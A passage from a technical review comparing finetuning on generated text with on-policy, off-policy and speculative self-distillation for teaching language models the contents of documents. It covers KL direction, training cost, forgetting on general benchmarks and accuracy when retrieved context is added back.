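Finetuning on generated answers beat on-policy distillation in all four columns. It also beat off-policy distillation with Llama, but not with Qwen. These results are much less favourable to distillation than those of Kujanpää and colleagues. One difference is that they softened both models' probabilities with a high temperature, so that unlikely tokens counted for more. But removing the softening lowered their scores by only one to two points, too little to explain the disagreement.

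Using an artificial document that lists random codes for 64 keys, Cho and colleagues identified two causes of the on-policy failure. One is the direction of the KL divergence. The formula given earlier is the forward KL, which weights each token by the teacher's probability. Many on-policy methods use the reverse KL, KL(student ‖ teacher), which weights each token by the student's probability. If the student gives a token a very low probability, reverse KL hardly raises it.

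Suppose the teacher gives "brask" 0.9 and the student gives it 0.001, with "florn" taking the rest in each case. A step of size 1 on the forward KL raises the student's score for "brask" by 0.9 − 0.001 = 0.899. The same step on the reverse KL raises it by:

0.001 × (ln(0.9 / 0.001) + KL(student ‖ teacher)) = 0.001 × (6.80 + 2.29) ≈ 0.009

That is about a hundredth as much, and the facts most worth learning from a document are often the ones to which the student assigns the lowest probability.

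The other reason on-policy training fails on long codes is that the student rarely generates the correct text. If the code is ABCD and the student writes X first, the rest of that example trains it on what follows X. It can't learn that B follows A until it has learned to begin with A. In the experiments, on-policy training with forward KL worked for short codes but collapsed on codes longer than a few dozen tokens.

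The direction of the KL divergence explains much of the deficit in the table. When Cho and colleagues switched on-policy distillation from reverse to forward KL, Llama's BioASQ score rose from 0.324 to 0.450, about the same as finetuning's 0.446. Shenfeld and colleagues had also found that forward KL worked best in practice, which may help explain why their on-policy results were better.

Their remedy, adaptive-policy distillation, measures the forward KL at every position and turns it into a weight between 0 and 1:

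g = 1 − exp(−KL / τ)

With the setting they used, τ = 0.3, the divergence of 0.58 in the two-token example gives g ≈ 0.86. The next token then comes mostly from the teacher's probabilities, and the loss is mostly forward KL. Where the models agree, g is close to 0 and training stays on-policy. Among the trained models, this method scored highest in all four columns, though well below the untrained model with the document in its prompt. Its lead over finetuning may be partly because it draws new tokens from the teacher throughout training, whereas the finetuned model was trained on the same answers ten times. Resampling the teacher's answers alone raised off-policy distillation with Llama on QASPER from 0.442 to 0.515.

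*Speculative Self-Distillation enables Efficient Knowledge Internalization* (Talaei, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) reports a related failure. The student learns from its disagreement with the teacher, so the paper measured how that disagreement changes along an answer. When a question concerns a company's marketing team, a student that knows nothing about the company drifts into a generic description. Given that description, the teacher predicts more of the same. On chemistry questions, the disagreement at positions beyond 512 tokens was 17 times smaller than near the start, so most of each on-policy answer taught the student little.

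In one method, the student writes by default and the teacher supplies a token wherever the two models disagree by more than a threshold. On a fictional company memo, a Wikipedia article and chemistry questions, this method came within 1.4 points of the best on-policy accuracy while training on 38% to 69% fewer tokens. Off-policy training, which finetunes the student on the teacher's answers or matches the teacher's probabilities on them, improved fastest early on. It then levelled off at a lower score on the Wikipedia article and the chemistry questions, but ended close to the new method on the memo.

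### Cost and forgetting

Finetuning on fixed text is the fastest option per token. Talaei and colleagues timed a 4B model on the chemistry questions and found that a million training tokens took 8.7 minutes with finetuning, 11.3 with off-policy distillation and 41.5 with on-policy distillation, which generates new answers as it trains. Their own method took about as long per token as on-policy distillation and used a second GPU for the teacher, but it reached the on-policy method's best accuracy in 130 minutes instead of 414. Shenfeld and colleagues report that on-policy distillation takes about 2.5 times the computation and four times the training time of finetuning.

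Distillation also requires access to the teacher's probabilities and a vocabulary shared by both models. Finetuning on generated text works with any generator, including one available only through an online service that returns text.

Talaei and colleagues also measured forgetting by training Qwen2.5-7B on chemistry questions and testing it on six general benchmarks. In every method, the teacher's prompt contained the question and the correct answer.

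| Method | Chemistry accuracy | Average change on general tests, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.2% | |
| Finetuning on the teacher's answers | 65.0% | −6.6 |
| Matching probabilities on the same answers | 65.3% | −6.7 |
| On-policy distillation | 71.0% | −4.5 |
| Speculative self-distillation | 73.5% | −1.4 |

Here the teacher's full probabilities made no difference on either measure, but having the student write some or all of the text helped. Much of the damage was to IFEval, which tests following exact instructions. Finetuning lowered the IFEval score from 72.9 to 47.0, and on-policy distillation lowered it to 49.5. The strong result for speculative self-distillation may partly reflect its learning rate, which was 0.00003 rather than the 0.00005 used in the other runs, since a smaller learning rate tends to reduce forgetting by itself.

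Kujanpää and colleagues compared how much a model forgot after different kinds of training on documents. On six subjects of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 38.3% before training, 34.0% after distillation and 31.9% after finetuning on generated answers. Distillation with a penalty for changing the model's answers to unrelated instructions scored 37.2%. Kaplan and colleagues showed that ordinary finetuning can use a similar penalty, so the gain from the penalty isn't specific to distillation.

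*Privileged Context as Drift in On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Davion and Rui, 2026) measures how much a model changes when it learns from a copy of itself that has extra context in its prompt. Davion and Rui did 27 training runs of Qwen2.5-7B, covering logic puzzles, questions over several documents and hard mathematics. The extra context was a worked solution, feedback on an earlier attempt or a reworded question, each from one of three sources. They measured drift as the KL divergence per token between the trained model and the original. Changing the kind of context typically changed the drift by a factor of 7.2, compared with 1.4 for changing its source.

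Drift did not reliably predict gains or losses. Accuracy on the logic puzzles rose by up to 49.5 points. Eight of the nine mathematics runs changed the model's outputs without a clear change in accuracy, and the ninth lost 7.7 points. Average scores on general tests never fell by more than 3.0 points, but IFEval scores fell by up to 8.3. Davion and Rui didn't use source documents as the teacher's context or include finetuning on generated text, and they ran each condition once.

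### Putting the context back

A company may distil a set of documents into a model and still retrieve passages from them for the prompt. *When Context Returns* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how students trained by on-policy distillation perform when the teacher's context is added to their prompts. Accuracy fell in 8 of 14 combinations of model and task. Llama-3.2-3B answered 74.8% of medical questions correctly without its system prompt and 65.3% with it, and adding the prompt turned 15.7% of its correct answers into wrong ones.

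The same measure is harder to interpret for the games. On FrozenLake, in which a player crosses a grid without falling into holes, 41.2% of the games a student won without hints became losses with them. But the student won only 52.6% of games with hints, so about 47% of those wins would have become losses if the results with and without hints were unrelated. The drop in its win rate from 63.8% to 52.6% is better evidence of harm.

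Wang and colleagues explain that ordinary on-policy distillation trains the student only without the context, which leaves its behaviour with the context unconstrained. They added a second loss that pulls the student's probabilities with the context towards its probabilities without it. This reduced the share of overturned answers in 12 of the 14 combinations, but it lowered the win rate with hints from 86.5% to 70.1% for a FrozenLake student that still benefited from them. They did only one training run per combination, and their contexts were instructions and hints, not documents.

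Park and colleagues describe a similar problem, the curse of overexposure, in models finetuned on generated text. For documents, the direct evidence favours distillation. When Kujanpää and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-3B retrieved passages, the distilled model beat the original on all four collections, by 0.3 to 3.1 points, while the finetuned model did worse than the original by 2.3 to 6.6 points. With the 14B model, both the distilled and finetuned versions did about as well as the original or better. *Training Plug-n-Play Knowledge Modules with Deep Context Distillation* found that its distilled modules worked poorly with retrieval unless trained further, so the result may depend on the distillation method.

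### Comparisons that are missing

None of these studies compares distillation with training on the reversals and cross-document conclusions that Lampinen and colleagues' generator writes. They also don't include Han and colleagues' mixture of questions and documents, or a model that, like Chaudhry and colleagues' reasoning model, has learned to work out unstated facts from the documents stored in its weights.

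Distillation alone may not overcome the reversal curse, because its loss covers only the answers. As in finetuning on generated questions and answers, the student gets no practice at producing a name that appears only in the questions. This could be tested on the celebrity dataset by generating questions in one direction only and comparing how well the distilled and finetuned models answer the reversed questions.
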